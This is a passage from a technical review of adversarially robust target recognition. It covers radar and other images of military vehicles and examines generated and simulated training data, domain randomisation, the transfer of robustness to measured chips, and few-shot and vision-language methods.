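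A proper test would apply Gowal and colleagues' recipe to a small part of MSTAR, vary the proportion of generated chips, and evaluate the networks with a white-box attack. The comparison network should be trained with the same number of updates but no generated chips. Labelling the generated chips could be difficult, since a classifier trained on eight chips per class is probably less accurate than the one that worked on CIFAR-10, which had 74.5% accuracy. However, Uesato and colleagues' results with a 48% labelling error suggest that the method may still work.

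### Signs of a failing generator

EDM2 produced realistic ships that were almost replicas of its training images, so realism alone is a poor test of a generator. Gowal and colleagues took equal numbers of training, test and generated images and found the closest neighbour of each generated image among them. With an ideal generator, a third of the neighbours would come from each group. If far more come from the training images than from the test images, the generator is probably copying. For the diffusion model, 29% came from the training images, 29% from the test images and 42% from the generated images.

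On MSTAR, a generator that copies its training images could pass this test, because the usual test chips closely resemble the training chips. The features used to measure closeness should also come from a network trained on radar images. Zhai, Liu and colleagues reject FID because its features come from a network trained on photographs of everyday objects.

Generated images can have the wrong labels. Cr-GAN can mix the features of two chips from different classes, and the result may belong to neither. This does little harm in pretraining without labels, but adversarial training would force the network to give a stable prediction for a vehicle that does not exist. To get their first million CIFAR-10 images, Wang and colleagues generated five million and kept the 20% in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. Such a filter is less reliable when the classifier is trained on few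 real chips. If it relies on the background, it will give a high score to a generated chip that shows the wrong vehicle on the expected terrain, so an expert should check a sample from each class.

**Implausible scattering.** Zhai, Liu and colleagues show how badly chosen training settings degrade generated radar chips. Giving too little weight to the discriminator's output blurred the vehicles and removed the speckle. Too little weight on reproducing real chips deformed the vehicles' shapes, and too much weight on variety added noise. They argue that the generator turns mixed features into physically valid chips because it has learned to reproduce real ones. But with eight chips per class, it has only 80 real examples to learn from, and its loss doesn't include a calculation of how radar waves reflect, which a physics-based simulator would perform.

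Some errors are easy to see, such as a shadow on the side facing the radar. A bright point in the wrong place is harder to spot because the chip can still look convincing. One check is to compare generated chips with measured chips taken from the same angle and held out of the generator's training data. This further shrinks an already small training set, but without the check, the trainer may be making the classifier robust around signatures that no vehicle has.

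## Training on simulated images and testing on measured ones

A physics-based simulator calculates chips from a 3D model of the vehicle. The model contains information that a generator trained on a few measured chips lacks, such as the vehicle's shape from every side, so the simulator can produce labelled chips of a vehicle that no available radar has imaged. But the classifier then learns from calculated signatures and has to recognise measured ones, which look different.

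### How a simulator produces a radar chip

The 3D model is a mesh, a surface made of small flat facets. Whoever runs the simulation assigns each facet a material, which determines how strongly and diffusely the facet reflects radar waves. Exact electromagnetic calculations take too long for a large training set, so simulators for target recognition use approximations that work when the vehicle is much larger than the wavelength.

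*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) compares two SAR simulators. Salsa casts a dense grid of rays from the radar's direction, traces each one as it bounces between surfaces, and calculates the field that the last facet reflects back. MOCEM searches a vehicle's mesh for the shapes that dominate its radar signature, such as flat plates and right-angled corners, and applies a formula to each.

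The echoes then have to become an image. Let $r_{n,p}$ be the distance from the antenna to reflecting point $n$ at pulse $p$, and let $A_n$ be the strength of that point's echo. In the kind of model that Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, use, the signal received at frequency $f_k$ is

$$E_{k,p} = \sum_n A_n \exp\left(-\frac{4\pi i f_k\, r_{n,p}}{c}\right)$$

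where $c$ is the speed of light. (In a full simulation, $A_n$ also varies with frequency and viewing angle.) A method called back-projection turns these signals into pixels. For each pixel, it reverses the phase that an echo from that spot would have and adds up all the samples. The samples reinforce each other where there is a reflecting point and mostly cancel elsewhere.

Small errors in the mesh matter because, by the formula, an echo changes sign if its point is a quarter of a wavelength too close to the radar. At MSTAR's wavelength of about 3 cm, that is only about 7.5 mm. When two strong echoes fall in the same pixel, such an error can make them cancel instead of reinforcing each other, and a bright point disappears.

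To save time on large training sets, the simulators Salsa and MOCEM calculate the echoes for only one antenna position, in the middle of the flight path. They place the echoes on a grid, then add the blur and noise of the real sensor. This leaves out how echoes strengthen and fade as the antenna moves.

### Results on SAMPLE

SAMPLE is a convenient test because it pairs simulated chips with measured ones. *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) found that an ordinary network trained only on the simulated chips scored about 50% on the measured ones. Accuracy was about 85% when 5% of the training data were measured, and over 90% with 10% or more. In SAMPLE, 5% is about four measured chips per class and 10% is about eight.

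A few measured chips therefore help a great deal, at least when they show the same vehicle as the test chips, as they do in SAMPLE. Four chips of a different T72 would probably help less.

Inkawhich and colleagues then tried to train networks without measured chips. Adversarial training alone raised accuracy by 21.5 points on average. An earlier experiment that added adversarial examples to simulated training chips had produced only a marginal gain, so the benefit evidently depends on the details of training. Other methods did better on SAMPLE. With a ResNet-18 network, adversarial training raised accuracy from 64% to 77%, while random noise combined with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised it to 88%. Averaging the predictions of several networks brought the best result above 95%.

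### Vehicle models from the internet

SAMPLE is an unusually favourable case. Its 3D models match the individual vehicles in the measured chips, and its makers shifted each measured chip so that the vehicle sits exactly where it does in the simulated partner. Camus and colleagues (2022) point out that nobody could align chips this way in practice, because choosing the simulated partner requires knowing which vehicle the chip shows.

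They created a harder test by simulating the ten MSTAR vehicles from 3D models they found on the internet. Comparing these with photographs and a vehicle manual revealed many errors:

- The ZIL131 truck was 40 cm too long and lacked its rear bumper and front winch.
- The D7 bulldozer was 30 cm too long, and its blade was raised instead of resting on the ground.
- The T72's turret pointed the wrong way, and its fuel drum was missing.
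- A wooden log on the back of the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun had the reflectivity of metal.

An MSTAR pixel covers about 20 cm, so an error of 40 cm can move a bright point by two pixels. An error of that size is plausible when an analyst has only a few photographs of an enemy vehicle.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 on measured chips after training on simulated chips alone. The last column shows its accuracy when the training chips were also shifted randomly by up to five pixels in each direction.

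| Training method | SAMPLE | MSTAR, internet models | MSTAR, internet models and random shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.8% | 23.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training | 76.8% | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.3% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5% | 21.9% | 36.9% |

The combination that did best on SAMPLE fell from 91% to 20% here, where guessing gives 10%. Adversarial training became the best method, and adding noise and dropout now made it worse. A trainer who chose a method by its SAMPLE score would have chosen badly for this task and could not have noticed the mistake during training, because Camus and colleagues saw every method converge well on the simulated chips.

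Poor simulation by MOCEM could have caused these results, so the researchers also tested networks trained on SAMPLE's own simulated chips. The measured test chips lacked the artificial alignment and included other individual T72s and BMP2s. The best accuracy was 49%, or 66% with random shifts. SAMPLE's high scores therefore depended heavily on the simulated and measured chips showing the same individual vehicle in the same position.

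### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the simulated conditions so widely that the real ones are likely to fall somewhere within the range. Robotics researchers developed it to train robots in simulation, and Camus and colleagues adapted it to radar. In every epoch, they altered each simulated chip at random in several ways:

- They set the resolution between about 0.2 and 0.35 m.
- They varied the brightness of the ground by a factor of up to about 30, and the sensor noise by a factor of up to 10.
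- They shifted the vehicle by up to five pixels in each direction.
- They deleted half of the vehicle's brightest points.

The last change forces the network to recognise a vehicle even when some expected reflections are missing, which may happen when the mesh is wrong. The simulator has to calculate each vehicle's echoes only once, because the other changes come afterwards. One consumer graphics card could produce more than 300,000 altered chips a minute.

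They combined this with adversarial training and reached 75% accuracy on the measured MSTAR chips. A one-step attack with an $\ell_2$ budget worked better than PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget. To see what each component contributed, they removed them one after another:

| Training and testing procedure | Accuracy on measured chips |
|---|---|
| Full method | 75.3% |
| No averaging over shifted copies of each test chip | 74.2% |
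| Also a single network instead of ten | 73.4% |
| Also ResNet-18 instead of the deeper DenseNet-121 | 66.7% |
| Also no adversarial training | 50.5% |
| Also no domain randomisation | 25.5% to 43.1% |
| Also no random shifts | 19.3% to 23.5% |

The last two rows give ranges because, without randomisation, the trainer has to pick one brightness for the ground. The lower figures come from ground that is much too dark, and the higher ones from ground close to MSTAR's brightness. Domain randomisation added 25 points in the first case but only 7 in the second. Much of its value is that the trainer doesn't need to know the conditions in advance.

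The size of each gain in the table depends on the order in which the techniques were removed. The earlier table allows a rough check, although its models were trained with a different attack. Adversarial training alone added 11 points to the 43.1% reached with random shifts and well-chosen ground, and domain randomisation alone added 7. Together they added 24, so neither makes the other redundant.

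Increasing the number of simulated training chips from 386 to 2,215 also raised accuracy, from 64% to 79%, in a test with five vehicle classes and SAMPLE's range of angles. Simulation appeals to someone with a small dataset mainly because generating more views takes only computing time.

Training on simulated chips can work as well as training on measured chips of a different vehicle of the same class. The full method scored 77% on the T72 and 80% on the BMP2, while networks trained on measured chips of one vehicle averaged 72% and 68% on other vehicles of the same class. The comparison is biased towards simulation, though, because the networks trained on measured chips used neither adversarial training nor domain randomisation.

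### Better physics and rougher ground

Later work kept the internet models and improved the simulation. In 2025, Camus and colleagues compared two simulators, MOCEM and Salsa, using the same meshes and materials in both and testing on the same measured MSTAR chips. Training on MOCEM's chips gave 80.6% accuracy, Salsa's gave 86.4%, and both together gave 87.9%. Since the meshes and materials were the same, the difference of almost 6 points between the simulators came from how they calculate echoes. Adding MOCEM's chips to Salsa's raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

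Some of the remaining errors are understandable, since the classifier trained on both sets labelled 20% of T72 chips as T62s, a similar-looking tank. Camus and colleagues report similar results on a second measured dataset with other vehicles and another radar. The team that simulated the chips and trained the classifier had never seen those test images, which makes it less likely that the method works only on MSTAR.

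In their 2026 paper, Camus and colleagues used Salsa to study the ground under the vehicle. Radar waves bounce between the two, so the surface changes the vehicle's signature. They simulated the same 21,600 chips with different surfaces and trained classifiers on each version:

| Ground in the simulated training chips | Accuracy on measured chips |
|---|---|
| No reflections between vehicle and ground | 77.9% |
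| Perfectly flat ground | 79.4% |
| Nine rough surfaces, each used separately | 82.3% to 86.4% |
| All nine surfaces mixed | 86.5% |

Picking the best surface from such a table would mean tuning on the test set. Training on a mixture of all nine surfaces avoids the choice and does just as well. Averaging five networks trained on the mixture raised accuracy to 87%.

Finer ray tracing did not improve accuracy. With one ray per square centimetre, Salsa produced all 21,600 chips in about 7 minutes on one graphics card, whereas simulating the same number with MOCEM for the 2022 paper took two weeks on two ordinary computers. Increasing the density to one ray per square millimetre took Salsa about 7 hours and left accuracy no higher. Extremely coarse tracing, with one ray per 0.1 square metres, reduced accuracy to 42%. Most of the effort now goes into adding varied vehicles and surroundings to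 the simulation. These classifiers still learned from one configuration of each vehicle, and Camus and colleagues plan to add rotated turrets and removable fuel tanks.

Trainers can also paste simulated vehicles into measured images of empty terrain. Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, did this with MSTAR backgrounds and adversarially trained two networks to find the vehicles. On measured vehicles pasted into other backgrounds, both networks reached about 90% average precision, a score that rewards finding all targets with few false alarms. They also found measured vehicles in their original surroundings, which suggests they weren't relying only on traces of the pasting.

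### Clean accuracy and robustness are separate results

The accuracies of these classifiers on measured chips are all clean accuracies. Adversarial training was used to improve recognition of unaltered measured chips, and it raised accuracy by 21.5 points on average for Inkawhich and colleagues and by 16 in the 2022 ablation. One plausible reason is that simulation errors are a kind of perturbation, so a network trained to withstand adversarial perturbations should rely less on faint details that the simulator gets wrong.

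Training with perturbations that resemble real simulation errors might work better than training with arbitrary changes to pixels. In *Adversarial physics-based augmentations for robust training using synthetic data*, Clark, Walters and Zelnio (2024) search for difficult backgrounds and sensor conditions during training. Goodwin and colleagues perturb the received radar signal before image formation.

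Results on photographs suggest that the gain in clean accuracy may not extend to every sensor. The standard test for photographs is VisDA, which contains 152,397 images rendered from 3D models, along with photographs of the same 12 kinds of object (*Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2017). *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) raised clean accuracy on VisDA from 43.1% to 47.2% by starting from an adversarially pretrained network. But *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Lo and Patel, 2022) found that adversarial training on the renderings lowered clean accuracy on photographs from 73.2% to 62.9%. Anyone simulating optical or infrared chips should therefore test whether adversarial training helps before relying on it.

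Accuracy on unaltered measured chips does not show that robustness carries over from simulated ones. A classifier could recognise 87% of unaltered measured chips and still fail on nearly all of them under attack. Particular caution is warranted because Camus and colleagues trained with one-step attacks, and training with such attacks left Zhai, Cai and colleagues' network with almost no robustness.

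Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether adversarial training on simulated radar, infrared or optical target images gives robustness on measured ones. Two experiments come close. Goodwin and colleagues trained and tested on simulated radar images of simple shapes such as cones and cylinders. In the Salsa paper, Camus and colleagues report that classifiers trained on all nine surfaces averaged 94% on adversarially perturbed chips, but those chips were also simulated, and the perturbations were meant to imitate the difference between simulation and measurement, not to measure robustness. That difference also matters for security, because perturbations computed on simulated data can carry over to models trained on measured data, as Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*.

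### When robustness should carry over

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, prove that robustness carries over if the two kinds of image are close enough. They define the average robustness $\rho$ of a classifier as the average distance from an image to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. For simulated chips $\tilde D$ and measured chips $D$ with the same class proportions,

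$$\left|\rho(\tilde D) - \rho(D)\right| \le W(\tilde D, D)$$

Here $W$ is the average distance between simulated and measured chips when they are paired within each class to make that average as small as possible. The proof uses the triangle inequality. If a simulated chip is a distance $w$ from its measured partner, an input that fools the classifier is at most $w$ farther from one chip than from the other. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

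The bound is probably too loose to guarantee anything for radar chips. If a bright point has a brightness of 0.8, the ground around it has 0.2, and the simulator places the point one pixel off, the $\ell_\infty$ distance between the simulated and measured chips is 0.6, about 19 times the usual budget of 8/255. If most pairs are this far apart, the theorem allows robustness on measured chips to be anything down to zero. Robustness need not be lost, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the difference in robustness.

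Sehwag and colleagues also trained networks on a million generated images alone and attacked them on real CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 53.1% with images from the best diffusion model and 32.4% with images from the worst of seven generators, compared with 48.7% for a network trained on the real images. Robustness can therefore carry over well from generated to real images, but these generators had learned from real CIFAR-10 images, so their output was probably much closer to real images than simulated radar chips are to measured ones.

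Their method for predicting which generator would work best could also help compare simulators. They trained a second network to tell generated images from real ones while an adversary perturbed both. An ordinary network could do this almost perfectly for every generator, so it couldn't be used to rank them. Under attack, the task became harder as the budget grew, and it became hard at smaller budgets for the generators whose images gave the most robust classifiers. This measure ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID did not. The method needs measured chips but no labels, so someone with an unlabelled archive could use it to choose between MOCEM and Salsa.

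### Evidence from rendered objects

VisDA's synthetic images are a closer parallel to simulated vehicles because they are rendered from 3D models, not generated by a network trained on photographs. *DART* (Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2024) reports that adversarial training on the renderings alone gave 19.0% clean accuracy and 17.2% robust accuracy on photographs. Training that also used pseudo-labelled photographs reached 57.5% robust accuracy.

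The low figure of 17.2% has two possible causes, which this ratio helps to separate:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon)}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

$R$ is the share of correctly classified images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Here $R$ is about 91%, so the network failed mainly because it could not recognise photographs even without an attack. Its stability seems to have carried over, but the high ratio is weak evidence of this, because a network that gives the same answer for most images would also be stable.

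In Lo and Patel's experiment, the network also used unlabelled photographs, but only to make its features for photographs and renderings similar. Adversarial training on the renderings gave 62.9% clean accuracy but only 27.1% under a one-step attack, where ordinary training gave 21.2%. Accuracy under attack was therefore about 43% of clean accuracy, so even this weak attack made most of the network's correct answers wrong. Perturbing the unlabelled photographs during training worked much better, giving 73.0% clean accuracy and 39.4% under attack.

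Using photographs does not guarantee good results. When Lo and Patel tried pseudo-labels, clean accuracy fell to 33.1% and robust accuracy was no better than with renderings. Newer methods have done better. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 74.6% clean accuracy and 55.7% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, both averaged over training on renderings to recognise photographs and the reverse.

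Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained robust networks on several kinds of image and found that robustness extended to a kind absent from training. Visual similarity, as measured by FID, had little to do with how well it extended, so realistic-looking simulated chips are no evidence that robustness will carry over to measured ones. Training on several sources may have helped, and a trainer could imitate this by combining simulators and varying the simulated ground.

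For now, a trainer who has unlabelled measured chips of the right vehicles should include them in adversarial training. A trainer with only simulated chips can expect useful clean accuracy from the methods of Camus and colleagues but has no basis for predicting robust accuracy on measured chips.

### The missing experiment

MSTAR and the existing simulators are enough for a direct test. It would have four steps:

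1. Simulate the ten MSTAR vehicles from internet models and train networks with the same domain randomisation. Some networks should use ordinary training, some the one-step attack of Camus and colleagues, and some ten-step PGD at 8/255.
2. Adversarially train a reference network on MSTAR's measured training chips.
3. Run AutoAttack or a similarly strong attack on every network at several budgets, both on held-out simulated chips and on the measured test chips.
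4. Report clean accuracy, robust accuracy and $R$ for both kinds of chip, along with how often the network gives each answer, to rule out one that is stable only because it keeps choosing the same class.

Suppose a network has 90% clean and 72% robust accuracy on simulated chips, so $R$ is 80%. If it has 75% clean and 60% robust accuracy on measured chips, $R$ is still 80%, and the drop in robust accuracy comes entirely from poorer recognition. Better simulation or a few measured chips might be enough to raise it. If clean accuracy on measured chips is still 75% but robust accuracy is only 15%, $R$ falls to 20%, and most of the robustness has not carried over. The trainer would probably need to include measured chips in the adversarial training.

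Repeating the test with increasingly inaccurate simulations would show how accurate a vehicle model has to be. A convenient way to make the simulations less accurate is to add random errors to the corner points of the mesh before simulating the chips, as Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues (2025) do in *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures*. Adding four or eight measured chips per class would show whether the large gain in clean accuracy on SAMPLE extends to robust accuracy.

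The experiment should also track robust accuracy on both simulated and measured chips throughout training. A trainer without measured chips has to use simulated ones for early stopping, but robust accuracy on measured chips may peak at a different time. The measured chips used for this tracking should be separate from the final test set.

Training with ten-step PGD would take only about a day per network on a graphics card similar to the one Camus and colleagues used. They needed a few hours to train each classifier with a one-step attack, and ten-step PGD takes five to six times as much computation.

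## Learning classes with only a handful of images

There may be five labelled images of a newly fielded vehicle, or only one. Few-shot learning tries to make up for this with labelled images of other classes that are easier to collect.

### The few-shot setting

Suppose an analyst has five images of each of five new vehicle types. These 25 labelled images are the support set, and the images the classifier must then identify are the query set. Researchers call this a 5-way 5-shot task, or 5-way 1-shot if each class has only one image. Before the classifier is given the support set, it is trained on many images of other classes, called base classes.

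Mini-ImageNet, a common benchmark, has 100 classes of 600 photographs each. It uses 64 as base classes, 16 for validation and 20 as new classes. CIFAR-FS divides CIFAR-100 in a similar way. A tester draws many tasks, each with five of the new classes, and averages the accuracy. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 20%, with or without an attack.

In meta-learning, the network trains on small tasks made from the base classes. For each task, an inner loop fine-tunes the network on the support images. An outer loop, or meta-update, then changes the starting weights so that the fine-tuned network does better on the query images.

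Meta-learning gives no adversarial robustness by itself. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) tested three meta-learning methods on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. Clean accuracy was 70% to 78%, but robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 was zero. The paper also tested adversarial fine-tuning on the support images, using a network trained by MAML, a method that fine-tunes all the weights. Robust accuracy rose only from 0.03% to 1.55%, while clean accuracy fell from 60% to 32%. Robustness therefore has to come mostly from training on the base classes.

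### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues proposed adversarial querying, which minimises

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(A(\theta,S),\,x+\delta,\,y\right)\right]$$

Here $S$ is a support set, $(x,y)$ is a query image with its label, and $A(\theta,S)$ gives the network's weights after fine-tuning on $S$. Each round of training has four steps:

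1. Draw a task from the base classes, with support and query images.
2. Fine-tune the network on the unaltered support images.
3. Use PGD to perturb the query images against the fine-tuned network.
4. Update the starting weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed query images, passing the gradient back through the fine-tuning.

This works because training imitates use. The classifier learns a new vehicle from clean images, then has to identify it in images an adversary has attacked. The loss in step 4 measures how well it does this.

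Perturbing the support images as well as the query images doubles the number of attacks to compute. With MAML on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, it also lowered clean accuracy from 33.5% to 30.0% and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 22.6%. With one image per class, it raised robust accuracy by about a percentage point, but only to 19%.

The table gives clean and then robust accuracy for adversarial querying with three methods that classify from a network's features in different ways.

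| Method | Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet (nearest class average) | 33.3% / 17.7% | 52.0% / 28.0% | 42.3% / 26.5% | 63.5% / 40.1% |
| R2-D2 (ridge regression) | 37.9% / 20.6% | 57.9% / 31.5% | 52.4% / 32.3% | 69.3% / 44.8% |
| MetaOptNet (support vector machine) | 43.7% / 18.4% | 60.7% / 28.1% | 53.3% / 30.7% | 71.1% / 43.8% |

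With one image per class on Mini-ImageNet, these classifiers were about as robust as one that always gives the same answer. Four more images per class raised robust accuracy by 10 to 14 points across the two datasets.

### Where to impose robustness

*On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared attacks in both loops of MAML with attacks in the meta-update alone. The tests used 1-shot Mini-ImageNet and an attack budget of 2/255, so the figures are not comparable with those above. Robust accuracy was nearly the same either way, at 22.9% with attacks in the meta-update alone. Adding adversarial fine-tuning on the new classes raised it to 23.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6%. Someone given a robust starting network can therefore fine-tune it on a few new images without adversarial training.

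Their method also keeps the loss on clean query images, which adversarial querying drops. In their comparison, adversarial querying was 2 points more robust but 11 points less accurate on clean images.

### A robust feature extractor with a new last layer

Meta-learning may not be necessary. In *A Simple Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Few-shot Image Classification*, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2022) adversarially trained an ordinary classifier on all the base classes at once. They then removed its last layer, froze the rest as a feature extractor, and fitted a new last layer to the unaltered support images.

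One version of the new layer is a linear classifier. The other compares a query image's features with a centroid for each class. For a support image with features $z$, the centroid is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m+1}\left(z+\sum_{i\in N(z)}\mu_i^{\text{base}}\right)$$

where $N(z)$ contains the $m$ base classes whose average features are closest to $z$. With several support images, the method averages their centroids. Subramanya and Pirsiavash used $m=2$, so two-thirds of each centroid comes from base classes. This may help because a base-class average comes from hundreds of images and contains little noise. In the Gaussian model, noise in the estimated class average was what the adversary exploited.

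They repeated the test of Wang, Xu and colleagues with the same type of small network and the same attack settings:

| Training method (1-shot Mini-ImageNet, 2/255) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MAML | 43.6% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial querying | 29.6% | 24.9% |
| MAML with attacks in the meta-update | 40.9% | 22.9% |
| MAML with attacks in the meta-update and contrastive learning | 38.6% | 26.8% |
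| Robust feature extractor, linear layer | 38.4% | 28.8% |
| Robust feature extractor, centroids | 39.2% | 30.8% |

Goldblum and colleagues had concluded the opposite. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet at 8/255, their robust feature extractor with an R2-D2 last layer had 25.3% robust accuracy, against 31.5% for adversarial querying. But its clean accuracy was only 39%, whereas Subramanya and Pirsiavash's linear version reached 61% with a larger network, so the earlier extractor was probably poorly trained. In the later comparison, robust accuracy was 32.2% for adversarial querying, 30.6% for the linear layer and 33.4% for the centroids. Without weight averaging, the centroids' robust accuracy fell to 30.4%, so weight averaging mattered more than the choice between centroids and adversarial querying.

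The centroids' lead on CIFAR-FS is less convincing. Subramanya and Pirsiavash report 39.1% for centroids and 34.2% for adversarial querying with five images per class, but Goldblum and colleagues had reached 44.8% with adversarial querying and the same number of images. Neither approach is clearly more robust. The feature extractor is easier to improve, though, because its base training is ordinary adversarial training, which can use unlabelled or generated images.

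The test most like vehicle recognition used photographs of 200 bird species, 100 of them as base classes. With five images of each new species, the centroid method reached 71.5% clean accuracy and 44.3% robust accuracy, while adversarial querying reached 68.4% and 37.1%. Closely related base classes may help, but bird photographs may be easier in other ways.

Two attempts to make better use of the support images failed. The first method samples artificial feature vectors around each new class and trains the last layer on them. It reached only 19.5% robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, perhaps because the artificial features resemble only clean images. The second method, adversarially training the linear layer on one support image per class, lowered robust accuracy from 19.6% to about 19%.

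### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can use the name of a class to recognize it. The best known, CLIP, learned from about 400 million image-text pairs. It compares an image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a tank" and picks the closest match. Prompt tuning replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors, which adds few parameters to train. Adversarial prompt tuning learns these vectors from perturbed images.

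Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Not to Learn*, found that this can reduce robustness on classes without training images. They started from TeCoA, an adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP, and adapted it with 16 images for each of some classes. Their own method, ADAPT, also trains decoy prompts to pick up shortcuts that work only on those classes, and pushes the main prompt away from the decoys. These are averages over 11 photograph datasets at 4/255, with clean accuracy first:

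| Method | Classes with training images | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA without adaptation | 44.5% / 14.6% | 42.2% / 16.1% |
| APT (text prompts) | 58.6% / 27.4% | 30.1% / 11.0% |
| FAP (text and image prompts) | 58.0% / 28.0% | 39.8% / 16.2% |
| ADAPT (text prompts) | 60.0% / 27.5% | 39.0% / 15.7% |
| ADAPT (text and image prompts) | 56.8% / 28.5% | 41.4% / 17.8% |

Adaptation nearly doubled robust accuracy on the classes with 16 images. With one image per class, the text version of ADAPT scored only 1.9 points higher than TeCoA. These results are for 100-step PGD attacks. An attack designed for ADAPT lowered its robust accuracy from 27.5% to 23.6%.

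The starting model mattered far more than the adaptation method. On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, ADAPT with text prompts reached 26.3% robust accuracy with the standard model and 61.2% with a larger one. Results also varied widely by subject. The version with text and image prompts reached 55.4% robust accuracy on satellite photographs of land types, but only 8.5% on aircraft types, which are more like military vehicles.

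Two other papers adapt CLIP in similar ways. *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports gains of more than 4 points over FAP on classes without training images. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds small trainable updates to CLIP's weights.

*ANROT-HELANet* (2025), a few-shot network that doesn't use text, reportedly withstands perturbations of up to $\varepsilon=0.30$, more than nine times the usual budget of 8/255. The few-shot methods above all stay below 50% robust accuracy at 8/255, so this claim is credible only if it holds under a strong white-box attack.

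### Base classes for a rarely imaged vehicle

The base classes should ideally be other vehicles seen by the same sensor. MSTAR has too few classes for this, since using five of its ten as new classes leaves five base classes, compared with 64 in Mini-ImageNet. The 40 civilian types in ATRNet-STAR are a better choice for radar.

Simulated vehicles can also serve as base classes. *Azimuth-Aware Discriminative Representation Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) trained a network on simulated chips and unlabelled MSTAR chips, then fitted its last layer to a few labelled MSTAR chips. With one labelled chip per class, its accuracy across the ten MSTAR classes was 47.7%. In tests with four classes, accuracy was 71.1% at a much steeper depression angle, 86.1% on vehicles with changed equipment and 66.6% on other versions of the vehicles.

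By comparison, *SAR ATR under Limited Training Data Via MobileNetV3* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used a small network without pretraining and reached 47.6% with ten chips per class and 85.5% with 20. The base classes and unlabelled chips may have replaced far fewer than the nine labelled chips per class that this comparison suggests, because the best limited-data classifier described earlier reached 48.7% with only two per class.

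The one-chip result may also be too optimistic for a new vehicle. The simulated chips came partly from SAMPLE, which includes five of the ten MSTAR vehicles, so the network may already have trained on simulated versions of them. The unlabelled chips came from the full MSTAR training set, so only the labels were scarce.

The choice of support chips also matters, because radar chips of the same vehicle look quite different when their azimuths are more than about 50° apart. A single chip is within 50° of only 28% of possible azimuths. Five chips at random azimuths raise that to about 80% on average, and five evenly spaced chips leave no azimuth more than 36° from a support chip. Five chips from a single short pass may be little better than one.

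These radar results all measure accuracy on clean images. Zhou and colleagues list both learning from few examples and resisting adversarial perturbations among the requirements for a recognition system. Goldblum and colleagues found zero robust accuracy after ordinary meta-learning, which gives reason to expect the same of radar classifiers without adversarial training. It would be useful to adversarially train a feature extractor on ATRNet-STAR, fit centroids to one or five MSTAR chips per class, and test the resulting classifier with a white-box attack.

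Ordinary photographs are much easier to obtain than radar images, but they are a weak substitute for radar base classes. Inkawhich's model pretrained on web photographs recognised the ATRNet-STAR vehicles far better after further training on other radar images. Photographs may be more useful for infrared, because both show a vehicle's outline, but the few-shot experiments on photographs don't test this. Robustness gains may not carry over even from one set of photographs to another. When Chen, Zhuang and colleagues adapted the text version of ADAPT on ImageNet and tested it on ten other datasets, robust accuracy averaged 11.7%, compared with 10.9% without adaptation. Infrared images of other vehicles, where they exist, are therefore a safer choice of base classes for an infrared model.

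### Errors in the support set

With only five support images per class, one mislabeled image can seriously distort a classifier. Suppose the classifier assigns each query image to the nearest class average, and that on some feature the average truck is at −1 and the average tank at +1. The boundary is then at 0. If one of $K$ tank images actually shows a typical truck, the tank average moves to $1-2/K$ and the boundary to $-1/K$. With 275 images per class, the boundary moves by less than 0.004. With five, it moves to −0.2, so an adversary can make the classifier call a typical truck a tank with a 20% smaller change to that feature. With one, the tank and truck averages are the same, so the feature no longer separates the classes.

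*Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels* (Liang, Rangrej et al., 2022) trains a network to give mislabelled support images less weight. The network matched leading methods when the labels were correct and did far better when some were wrong. With only five images, a second expert can also check every label with little effort.

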